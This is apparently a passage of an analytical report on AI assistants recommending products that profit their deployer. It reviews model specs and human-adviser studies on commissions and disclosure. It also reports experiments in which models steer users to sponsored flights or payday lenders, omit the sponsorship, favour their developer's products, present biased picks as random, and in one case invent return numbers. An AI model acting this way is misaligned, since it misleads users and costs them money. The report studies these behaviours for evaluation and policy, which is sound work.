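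The constitution handles this case better. Following an instruction to sell the $1,300 flight and hide the $480 one would work against the user's interests, and no ordinary business reason would excuse the false impression. Claude should refuse that part of the instruction. It might still show partner flights first, or it might tell the user that it can only help with partner flights, since a site may openly sell a limited range and the user could then look elsewhere.

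An acceptable business preference therefore becomes an instruction to work against the user somewhere between $15 and $820. Anthropic does not specify the threshold, and a fixed amount would suit a $500 flight better than a $300,000 mortgage. Anthropic leaves the decision to Claude's judgment, so the result is hard to predict from the text.

### Examples that avoid the difficult cases

Examples could supply some of the missing detail. OpenAI says its examples often use a hard prompt near an important decision boundary, to make the distinction clear. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples in the October 2026 version don't do this. His main criticism is that their answers are "overdetermined", meaning that several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants when those considerations conflict.

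The criticism seems right about examples in general, and it also applies to the older example about upgrading from the free plan. That user needs only quick coding hints and help with emails, and says money is tight. Almost any adviser would suggest staying on the free plan, even one that gave some weight to OpenAI's revenue. The accompanying comment is more useful for settling a close call than the example itself. In the Acme example, the customer asks for a competitor's product without indicating which product would suit them better, so the approved reply also doesn't have to weigh the shop's interest against the customer's.

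OpenAI could reply that clear examples help teach a principle and that no document can include every case. It makes a similar point when it compares the Model Spec to both a constitution and case law, since written principles need explicit rulings to resolve messy cases. A ruling on the two flights would have to settle whether the $40 may count when the user's estimated loss is $15, and whether the adviser must tell the user.

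## What payment does to human advisers, and whether disclosure helps

Both documents leave such cases largely to the model's judgment. Psychologists and economists have studied what payment does to the judgment of human advisers.

### How a tie band widens without a lie

*Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguishes justifiable factors, which a person thinks she should consider, such as the fare and the arrival time, from unjustifiable ones, which she wants to consider but knows she shouldn't, such as her commission. Hsee proposed that an unjustifiable factor has more influence when the justifiable ones are ambiguous, or "elastic", and two studies in different settings supported this. The commission affects how she interprets the justifiable factors, so she never has to cite it as a reason.

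Suppose a human agent who earns $40 on Flight B has to guess what landing forty minutes earlier is worth to a stranger, and any figure from $0 to $40 is defensible. An unpaid agent might choose the midpoint and recommend Flight B if it costs up to $20 extra. The paid agent thinks about evening traffic and how tired people are after a flight, settles on $35, and so recommends Flight B if it costs up to $35 extra. Both agents would truthfully say that they recommended the flight they thought was better.

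The effect grows with the number of soft factors, such as punctuality, legroom and the location of the terminal. Honest errors in valuing them partly cancel out, so three independent errors of about $10 each typically combine to about $17. If all three errors are $10 in favour of the option that pays the commission, they add up to $30.

Like the biased estimates considered earlier, this lean adds to any tie band. An agent who follows a $20 rule exactly as written now recommends the sponsored flight whenever the other one is less than $50 better.

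This stretching has a limit. Schweitzer and Hsee's *Stretching the Truth* (2002) reports four experiments on how people with a motive to mislead pass on uncertain information that only they hold. The vagueness of the information constrained what they reported, even when the incentives to misreport stayed the same. For example, if the traveller mentions that she has nothing planned that evening, the agent can no longer easily value the earlier arrival at $35.

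### Learning about the commission before or after

These results leave open whether advisers deceive only their clients or also themselves. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) tested this by having each adviser recommend one of two investments to a less informed client, with a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they examined the investments, and others only afterwards.

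The commission biased recommendations more when advisers knew about it from the start than when they learned of it after judging the investments. If they had simply been selling their recommendations, the order would not have mattered, since the payment was the same. An adviser who has already decided that the first investment is better can't recommend the second without noticing that she is doing it for the money. If she knows about the commission first, she can interpret the evidence in favor of the second investment and may never notice that the money influenced her.

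Chen and Gesche's *Persistent Bias in Advice-Giving* shows that such a reading can outlast the payment. Advisers chose among three investments, the riskiest of which was designed to appeal only to people who enjoy risk. About half of the advisers offered a bonus for recommending it did so, compared with 4% of those without a bonus. After the bonus ended, the first group was still almost six times as likely as the second to recommend it. The bonus also affected what advisers chose for themselves, which is hard to explain if they had only been misleading their clients.

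These experiments were short, the payments were small, and the participants had no professional reputation to protect. They are better evidence of how the bias works than of how large it is in a real office.

### What financial advisers told mystery shoppers

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors pose as ordinary savers and visit financial advisers. The auditors made more than 250 visits in and around Boston and asked how to invest retirement savings held outside an employer's plan (Schoar 2015, *Middle Class Economics Forum*).

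The auditors presented different portfolios. Some wanted to chase last year's best returns, a mistake that can earn an adviser fees. Others held too much of their employer's stock, which an adviser could profit from correcting. Another group already held the diversified index funds a textbook would recommend, which copy a market index and charge very little. An adviser who only wanted to please clients would have left this last group's portfolios alone.

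The advisers often encouraged the clients who were chasing returns, and they pushed actively managed funds, which charge more, even on clients who already had the low-cost portfolio. They strongly urged a move into active funds in half of the sessions and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

For the average investor this was not a close call, since research on fund returns favours low-cost index funds. But an adviser could easily make it look like one in a single meeting. Nobody can prove that a particular active fund won't beat the market over the next ten years, so the adviser can sound reasonable by citing the manager's record or the client's goals. The pattern becomes obvious only when someone compares many meetings.

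The audit could not show whether the advisers believed what they said. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) provides better evidence because its Canadian data include the advisers' own investments. The advisers traded often, chased returns and bought expensive active funds for themselves. After fees, their portfolios trailed the benchmark by about 3% a year, much like their clients', and they kept investing this way after leaving the industry. Much of the bad advice was apparently sincere, so removing commissions might not improve it quickly. The advisers may have learned these beliefs in an industry that depends on the fees, but the study does not establish where the beliefs came from.

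### What a duty to the client changes

Schoar reports that in the Boston audit, advisers with a fiduciary duty were less likely than those registered only as brokers to move people out of index funds or to reinforce mistaken beliefs. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the duty, because conscientious people may be more likely to choose jobs that carry it.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, get closer to isolating the effect of fiduciary duty by using differences in common law between American states. They studied sales of deferred annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer now and can draw an income later. Fiduciary duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, or $250 a year on savings of $100,000.

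The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%, an effect opponents of stricter rules have long warned of. A duty may raise a firm's fixed costs, such as compliance staff, whether its advice is good or bad. It may also make bad advice itself more expensive, perhaps because clients can sue over it. Either effect could explain the changes in the data, but only the second directly gives a firm that stays in business a reason to advise better. Bhattacharya and colleagues used a model of entry and advice to separate the two and found evidence of both. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. Because the simulations concern the quality of advice, they do not settle whether the improvement would be worth losing still more advisers.

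*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examined variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments they hold. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. Sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

That result can be compared with the training score described earlier, in which *w* is the weight on the site's revenue. If the two sensitivities are in comparable units, the brokers' market behaved as though *w* were about 4, which is 80 times the 0.05 assumed for the travel site. With *w* at 4, the adviser would recommend Flight B for its $40 commission as long as it was less than $160 worse for the user. The comparison is loose, because sales also depend on what clients accept and what insurers offer, but it suggests that 0.05 is too low for a typical paid adviser.

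Sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52% after the Department of Labor proposed in 2016 to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard, a rule that an appeals court struck down two years later. The size of the fall suggests that many of the expensive annuities were worse for buyers than the cheaper ones. However, neither annuity study separates bad sales from close calls that the commission decided.

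### The jars of coins

Lawmakers more often ask advisers to disclose their conflicts than hold them to a fiduciary duty, which is more demanding. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure appears in nearly all policies meant to limit the harm from conflicts of interest. Disclosure costs firms little, and in principle it lets clients decide how much to trust the advice.

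Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effects of payment and disclosure with jars of coins. One participant, the estimator, saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value. Another, the adviser, could examine the jar up close and passed a suggestion to the estimator, who earned more for an accurate guess. In one of three arrangements, the adviser also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, the adviser earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator knew this in only one of them.

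| | Adviser's average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more cautious. They guessed about $6 below the suggestion when they knew about the conflict, compared with about $3 when they didn't. But the advisers raised their suggestions by about $4, which more than offset the extra caution. Estimators earned the least, and advisers the most, when the conflict was disclosed.

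Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations for why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser inflates her advice because she expects the client to discount it. The second is moral licensing, in which an adviser feels freer to be biased because she has warned the client. Both can affect the same adviser, but they call for different remedies. Punishing exaggeration might stop a calculating adviser, but one who feels she has been fair may not think the punishment applies to her.

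The dollar amounts don't carry over directly to flights. An adviser can suggest $24 instead of $20 for a jar, but she either recommends Flight B or doesn't. She can still praise it more warmly, or become less strict about which flights count as comparable.

### Why later experiments disagree

Other studies have not always found the same harm. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deceptive advice was as common with disclosure as without it, and that advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure could reduce bias if investors could also punish the adviser.

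In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Such competition works only if clients eventually find out how good the advice was. They can do that by counting the coins in a jar, but a traveller who took Flight B rarely learns what Flight A would have been like.

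Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss feedback, sanctions and social norms as real-world factors that might make disclosure work. They are sceptical of the encouraging experiments because they think disclosure works best in laboratory settings where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A client who knows that can ignore the advice altogether. Most real advice is partly right and comes from someone who believes it, so the client has to decide how much of it to ignore.

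I think the central difficulty with telling the traveller about the $40 is that she learns the size of the payment but not the weight, *w*, that the adviser gave it. She should treat the recommendation as if Flight B had an unearned advantage of $2 if *w* is 0.05, or $160 if *w* is 4. The disclosure would be the same in both cases, and so would "we may earn a commission".

Experienced clients can sometimes work out how much to discount an adviser's recommendation. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, compared how large and small investors traded after stock analysts issued recommendations. Large investors discounted the recommendations, while small ones tended to take them literally, although information about analysts' incentives was available to both groups. Someone who books two holidays a year is much more like a small investor than a large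 one.

Clients can also overreact to disclosure. Federal Trade Commission economists James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo (2004) showed loan descriptions to more than 500 recent mortgage customers. Some of the descriptions disclosed what the mortgage broker would earn. The disclosure confused many people about which loan was cheaper and turned them against brokers' loans, even when those cost the same as a bank's or less. A customer of the travel site would make a similar mistake by avoiding Flight B because of the commission when it was the better flight.

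### When telling the client helps

Even a client who distrusts the advice may follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that clients who heard an adviser disclose a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it. Turning down the advice could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, when clients could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

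The most useful remedy in the 2011 experiments by Cain and colleagues was to put biased advice next to unbiased advice. Clients discounted the biased advice more adequately when they saw an explicit contrast between the two. The contrast helps clients who don't know how much to discount, because they can see how far the two answers differ. In the flight example, the traveller would see what an adviser without the commission would have recommended, and wouldn't have to guess how $40 affects an adviser.

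Field evidence on ordinary disclosure is discouraging. Germany required financial advisers to start sessions by explaining in detail how they were paid. Schoar told a forum in the US House of Representatives that the rule had no noticeable impact, because advisers can easily overwhelm clients with information. She was also wary of the British ban on commissions, because it might favour advisers tied to a single fund company over independent ones. She preferred a stronger fiduciary standard as a compromise.

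Disclosure could still do some good even if clients ignore it. A firm may turn down a payment it would be embarrassed to publish, and regulators or journalists can use the published terms. This benefit depends on the disclosure being specific, because a statement like "We may earn a commission" is too vague to embarrass a firm.

### Do users notice advertising in an answer?

In all of these experiments, the client at least had a separate disclosure to read. When a chatbot works an advertisement into its answer, the user may not know to discount any of it.

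In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inserted personalised product ads into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Each participant used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads, and they rated the replies with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less. The high ratings therefore don't show that users consented to the ads, though a site that judged its assistant by user satisfaction alone would have counted the hidden ads as an improvement.

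*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured both what people chose and what they noticed. In two experiments, 2,012 participants picked a book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The experimenters secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine gave sponsored books prominent placement, 22.4% of people chose one, barely above the 20% expected from random picking. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

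Most participants did not notice the steering, and fewer than one in ten did when the experimenters told the model to conceal its intent. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, which suggests that the conversation itself persuaded participants and that the label was easy to disregard.

Books are a good test of close calls because a reader could enjoy many titles in a large catalogue about equally. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence of harm, since some participants probably ended up with a book they liked as much as the one they would otherwise have chosen. But it does show how much a deployer could gain from close calls. Where products really are similar, raising the sponsored share of sales from about a fifth to three-fifths would be worth a great deal to sellers, and few buyers would complain.

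### What carries over to models

The findings about clients apply most directly to AI advisers, because the person receiving the advice is still human. Users who know that an AI adviser earns a commission will probably also discount its advice too little, and they have even less information about how much the commission influenced it. The social pressure may be weaker, since turning down a chatbot's suggestion is less awkward than turning down a person's. But a chatbot can keep talking for as long as the user does, and the book experiment suggests that conversation is persuasive.

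The findings about advisers need more care when applied to models, because Hsee's explanation involves someone who wants the money and also wants to think well of herself. A model receives no commission, and we needn't assume it has a self-image to protect. Elastic reasons could still produce a similar pattern in a model through training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for revenue and penalises it for false statements. The developer would penalise the model for misstating the fare, but not for valuing the earlier arrival at $35 instead of $20. Training would therefore tend to bias the model's soft judgments, which is also where Hsee found bias in people. This is a prediction from how training works, and the experiments on people can't confirm it.

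Strategic exaggeration could return in the same way. If a site adds a commission notice and bookings of Flight B fall, a system tuned to increase bookings may learn warmer wording that restores them, even if nobody at the site intends it. There is less reason to expect moral licensing from a model, but the staff who write its instructions could easily feel that a notice at the bottom of the page entitles them to sell harder.

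The timing result from *Bribing the Self* is the easiest to apply. A human broker knows her pay scale before the client walks in and can't forget it during the meeting. A travel site can have its model compare flights without any information about commissions, save the result, and only then reveal which flight pays a commission. But this works only if the model hasn't already learned to favour the sponsor in training and the prompt doesn't reveal the sponsor. Chen and Gesche's advisers stayed biased after the bonus was gone, and a model fine-tuned on revenue could also keep recommending an airline whose contract has ended.

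The effects of fiduciary duty carry over to the companies that deploy AI advisers but not to the models, because a lawsuit threatens the deployer's profits. A deployer with this duty would have a reason to change the system prompt and could do so for every user overnight, whereas a brokerage has to retrain its staff. Without the duty, the deployer could just as quickly make the model start favoring sponsored flights.

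Users of AI advisers can get a second opinion more easily than the clients in these studies could. Consulting another human adviser takes time and money and may offend the first one, while a traveller can put the same question to another AI assistant in under a minute. That gives her something close to the contrast that helped in the 2011 experiments, provided that the second assistant has no stake in the answer and searches beyond the flights the first one selected.

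## What models recommend when the deployer profits

Researchers can put the same request to a model hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with a human adviser. In April 2026 Wu and colleagues did this with the flight-booking assistant described earlier.

### The flight-booking test

The experiment covered 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A traveller wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two flights. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour three sponsoring airlines, which were drawn at random for each trial so that any preference for a particular airline would cancel out. Two rewordings of the request made no significant difference.

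The study ran 100 trials per model for each combination of reasoning setting and user type. The first column of the table gives averages for five of the models, and the other columns come from later experiments in the study. Ranges cover different users and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Raised it after the user had chosen another | Left out the sponsorship when raising it | Suggested a sponsored payday lender |
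|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | at least 60% |
| Qwen-3 Next 80B | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

Claude's 28% is an average of its results with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. With extended thinking, it never recommended the sponsored flight, so it must have done so in about 56% of trials without it. If a travel site turned the feature off to save money, the same model would recommend sponsored flights much more often.

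### Richer users, longer reasoning

Half of the users sounded well off, like a neurosurgeon or a senior attorney, and half sounded short of money, like a warehouse worker or a single parent. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to the well-off users 64% of the time and to the others 49% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was 57 percentage points. A neurosurgeon gets nothing for the extra several hundred dollars, though a model might favor the sponsored flight because the money matters less to her.

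The two groups also gave different reasons for flying. The well-off users wanted to go to a concert or see friends, while the others had a relative who needed care or a problem with a landlord. So some of the gap may be due to how the models respond to emergencies rather than to wealth.

Reasoning widened the gap by raising the rate for well-off users by about 17 points. It also seemed to lower the rate for the others by 9 points, but that change was within the margin of error. The effect of model size varied by family. Bigger Claude and Gemini models favoured the sponsor much less than smaller ones did, while bigger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favoured it more.

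### A habit or a calculation?

Wu and colleagues then ran the test with the user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the site's commission both specified. For each model they fitted an equation that separates a general tendency to favour sponsors from a response to what each side stands to gain or lose:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra fare / user's wealth) + γ × commission

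The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight to the chance that it doesn't. A high β means the model is less likely to recommend the flight when the extra fare is a large share of the user's money, and a high γ means it responds to the size of the commission. The last two terms are measured in standard deviations from their averages, so α is the model's base tendency in an average case.

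According to this equation, α should be in log-odds, where 0 means an even chance, but the published tables give it as a probability. They list 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus with extended thinking, which never chose the sponsored flight, and 1.00 for Grok 4.1 Fast, which almost always did. As log-odds, those values would mean 50% and 73%, which don't fit the models' behaviour.

In an average case, GPT-5.1 with reasoning recommends the sponsored flight 33% of the time (α = 0.33). The rate rises to 53% if the extra fare shrinks by one standard deviation relative to the user's wealth (β = 0.81), but only to 41% if the commission grows by one standard deviation (γ = 0.35). Most models also responded more to the user's extra cost than to the site's commission, and several barely responded to the commission.

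Maier and colleagues found the same in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed its rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. Their α of 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, so it matches the original 0.86 much less closely than they report.

The fine-tuned model described at the start of the report weighed each dollar for the site against each dollar for the user. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems instead to favour sponsors by default, except when the user is too poor. This tendency could be especially strong in a close call, because the extra price is too small a share of the user's money to do much to counter it. For a user with $5,000, Flight B's extra $15 is 0.3% of her money, compared with roughly 15% for the extra fare in the experiment. The claim about close calls is an extrapolation,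 since nobody fitted the equation to price gaps that small.

Some models wrongly recommended the more expensive of two flights to users who couldn't afford it. When the user could afford only the cheaper one, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average. When a hard-pressed user could afford neither, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive one 93% of the time.

### What the models left out

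In the next experiment, the user asked the assistant to book a flight on a particular airline that did not sponsor the site, and Wu and colleagues checked whether it brought up a sponsored flight anyway. Every model did so at least some of the time. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the paper's text gives rates of 28% for hard-pressed users and 50% for well-off ones, but its table gives the 56% to 90% shown above.

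Suggesting an alternative can help the user. A traveller who asks for Flight A may be glad to hear that another flight would get her to Lisbon forty minutes earlier for $15 more. In the experiment, though, the alternative cost about twice as much and offered no obvious advantage.

The models made no detectable false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but their adjectives were less reliable, which matches what Hsee found in people. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described it more favourably than the requested one about 95% of the time. Sponsors were assigned at random, so an honest comparison would have favoured the sponsored flight at most half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably.

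The stronger models rarely hid prices, but they often failed to mention sponsorship. On average, 65% of the replies that raised a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsors least often of the five models in the table and also disclosed them least often. Wu and colleagues measured omission, though they call it concealment. The prompt did not ask for disclosure, and a model may not mention a sponsorship unless told to.

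The measured rate of concealment depends on which model grades the replies. Maier and colleagues had several models grade the same 1,000 open-model replies, some of which never mentioned the sponsored flight. GPT-4o, the grader in the original study, marked 33% of them as concealment, while gpt-oss-120b marked 5%. Among the replies that mentioned the flight, GPT-4o's figure was 72%, close to the original result.

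### Homework help and payday loans

A third experiment replaced the booking site with a general assistant, with instructions in its system prompt to promote sponsors "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". In one version the sponsors were study services and the user wanted help with a maths problem. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, so the user had little need for a study service. Grok 4.1 Fast still advertised a study service in 47% of its replies, compared with 25% for Claude 4.5 Opus and none for GPT-5.1.

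In the other version, the sponsors were two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and the user was short of money. Of the ten models tested, only Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders. The other nine suggested them at least 60% of the time. One user needed insulin for a younger brother, which might justify an expensive loan. Another had just gambled away his life savings. It is hard to see how a payday loan would benefit him, and the prompt asked models to promote the lenders only if that would benefit the user.

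Maier and colleagues found even higher rates of promotion, in 958 of 1,000 replies from ten open models and all 200 from two OpenAI models. They counted a reply as a promotion if it contained certain words, including "payday loan", so a reply warning against payday loans would count too. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the error at below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish this.

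### Who can talk the model out of it

A deployer could try to protect its users by telling the model to put their interests first. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to a system prompt that still asked the model to favour sponsors. The sentence told the model to serve only the customer's interest, serve only the site's, or consider both equally. Most models moved in the expected direction, but many still recommended the sponsored flight to some customers when told to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often under almost every version of the sentence, frequently more than 90% of the time even with the customer-only version. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often, whichever party the sentence named.

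Users had more success. In May 2026, after correcting several faults in their pipeline, Maier and colleagues tested ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. They added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| What the user adds | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
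| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The 46.9% figure also depends on the grader, and rose to 65% and 71% when two other models did the grading. The drop after a request for a table is much more certain, because the rate fell below 2% with all three graders.

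The paper's title attributes the best request's success to the table, but that request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. In the open models, that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. It suits an experiment in which the cheap flight is plainly better. In a close call, a model following it would recommend Flight A to every traveller, including those who would pay $40 to arrive earlier. A traveller choosing between Flights A and B would do better to ask for the table and choose for herself.

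### Disloyalty or obedience?

The system prompt asked the models to favour sponsors, so perhaps they were only doing what the deployer wanted. OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications both let a deployer promote its partners within limits. On this view, the flight test measures how readily a model follows a mild instruction, and a model that never recommended a sponsor would be failing to follow a legitimate one.

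Wu and colleagues reply that they encouraged the models but didn't order them, so a model that declined would not have disobeyed instructions. This is only partly convincing, because most shop assistants whose manager says "try to steer people towards our partners" would understand what the manager wanted, even without a strict order.

Some of the evidence supports the reading that models are obeying instructions. The amount the site earned hardly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations, as we would expect if the model was following a rule rather than trying to make sales. One line from the user changed most models' answers. Sponsorship alone also doesn't seem to make models favor a product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI agents that shop for a user and found that a "Sponsored" tag made them less likely to choose a product. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial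 Influence Channel*, cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma that varied which party a shopping agent works for. Wadi and Ma attribute sponsorship bias to the role the agent is given.

Obedience doesn't fully explain these results, however. The payday-loan prompt limited promotion to cases where it would benefit the user. No prompt included an instruction to leave out the sponsorship. And GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored flights more often after an instruction to serve only the customer.

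Who can fix the problem depends on why the model steers users. If it is only following instructions, the travel site can stop the steering by deleting a line from its system prompt. If the model favours its deployer without being told to, only the model developer can fully correct it, and a site that never mentions sponsors could still have a biased adviser.

### A preference for the developer's own products

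*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models show bias without being instructed to. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

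In another test, closer to ordinary advice, the user had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that people can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the dull offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Any single reply would look like a sensible list of papers. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its replies when Anthropic was making the offer, while most models almost never mentioned one in any version of the test.

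The same researchers also tested coding agents as judges, asking them to choose the best of four answers to a question. One model wrote all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models, so no label should have won more than a quarter of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label over Claude's on one of two sets of questions. Telling the agents to load the questions and answers without the labels removed the bias in both agents.

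These results are not a fair ranking of companies. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than its competitors, and many of the effects were small.

A preference of this kind may depend on the identity a model adopts. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models that were given a false identity in the prompt preferred the company behind that identity, even when the company was fictional. Travel sites commonly give their assistants a name and an employer, which might be enough to make a model favour the site's own hotels without any instruction or commission. But the study measured how strongly models associated company names with good qualities, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effect extends to recommendations.

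### When the options really are equal

The flight test's main limit is that its two fares were too far apart to make the choice a close call. Other experiments have used equal or nearly equal options, but most of them had no sponsor.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to recommend from sets of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. One product had a real brand name and nine had invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. In further trials, a rating lead of about 0.075 stars or a discount of about 7% was enough for an unknown brand to win half the time.

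Choosing the familiar name is reasonable, since a shopper with nothing else to go on might do the same. More important for close calls, a preference can decide every tie and still be outweighed by a small difference in quality. Across all conditions, brand explained only about 1% of the variation in how the models ranked products. Sponsorship could work the same way, as in the fine-tuned model with the $2 threshold.

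Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tie-breaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activity they had separately said they preferred, even when they could have used the time on a clock to choose at random. They mostly presented the result to the user as random.

The book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to combining a close call with a sponsor. But the chatbot was instructed to persuade people, so its success is weaker evidence of what a model would do after a mild request.

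### Newer models

GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and the other leading models in the flight test date from late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. No published test appears to measure how often a current flagship model recommends each of two equally good options when one pays its deployer a commission. Two experiments from autumn 2026 examine related behaviour in newer models.

Li studied whether a sponsor can influence the questions an adviser asks. GPT-6 Sol saw two products, each strong on a different feature, and asked a simulated customer one question. A separate copy of the model, which wasn't told which product was sponsored, then recommended one based on the customer's answer. When GPT-6 Sol was told only that the platform would benefit from one product and that it should stay helpful, no recommendation changed. When it was told to ask about the sponsored product's main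 strength and not about its rival's, recommendations of the sponsored product rose from 40% to 70%.

In the second case, the copy that made the recommendation could honestly choose the wrong product because it had been given only part of what the customer cared about. A travel site could cause the same error by asking "Would you like to arrive earlier?" and never asking about price. The milder prompt had no effect, which is encouraging, but the test used 40 invented cases, and the copy that chose the product never saw the commercial instruction. GPT-6 Sol might still favour a sponsor when it makes the recommendation itself.

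In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, under one of six kinds of pressure, including sponsorship. They checked whether the model's report to the user was misleading, not whether it chose the sponsor's product. Across all six pressures, they found no misleading reports from Claude Opus 5, and rates of about 2% for GPT-6 Astra, 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

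Low rates on this test suggest that a model would be less likely to hide what it had done for a sponsor, but they don't show that it would refuse to favour one. A model can also refuse to favour a sponsor and still be dishonest. In one task, GLM 5.3 FlashX rejected an instruction that favoured a sponsor, then invented return numbers for a purchase it had failed to send back.

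## Whether a deployer's profit may ever break the tie

Many models favour a sponsor when their deployer encourages it. Experiments on models can't settle whether a deployer may ask them to do so when the options are equally good for the user, because that is a moral question.

### The case for permission

The case for letting profit break a tie is strongest when the options are identical. Two resellers offer the same seat to Lisbon at the same fare and on the same terms, but one of them pays the travel site $40 for the booking. If the site picks that reseller, it gains $40 and the user loses nothing. The other reseller loses a sale, but it had no better claim to it.

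The commission may also help pay for an assistant that is free to the user. The site has to name one reseller, and choosing at random would be no better for the user. Shops openly do much the same thing. A bookseller whose customer asks for "any good thriller" may hand over the one with the larger margin, and few customers would feel cheated if they found out.

If the site gave the user $1 of its $40 commission, the sponsored seat would be the better one for her, and even a strictly loyal adviser should recommend it. A ban on considering the commission therefore can't rest on the idea that users are better off when sites turn such payments down. A critic might ask why the site keeps the whole $40, but that objection is about how the site and the user share the gain.

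Some of these premises are weaker than they look. Most chat assistants can show both options, so the site has to choose for the user only in special cases, such as when she tells an agent to "book whatever's best by noon" and goes into a meeting.

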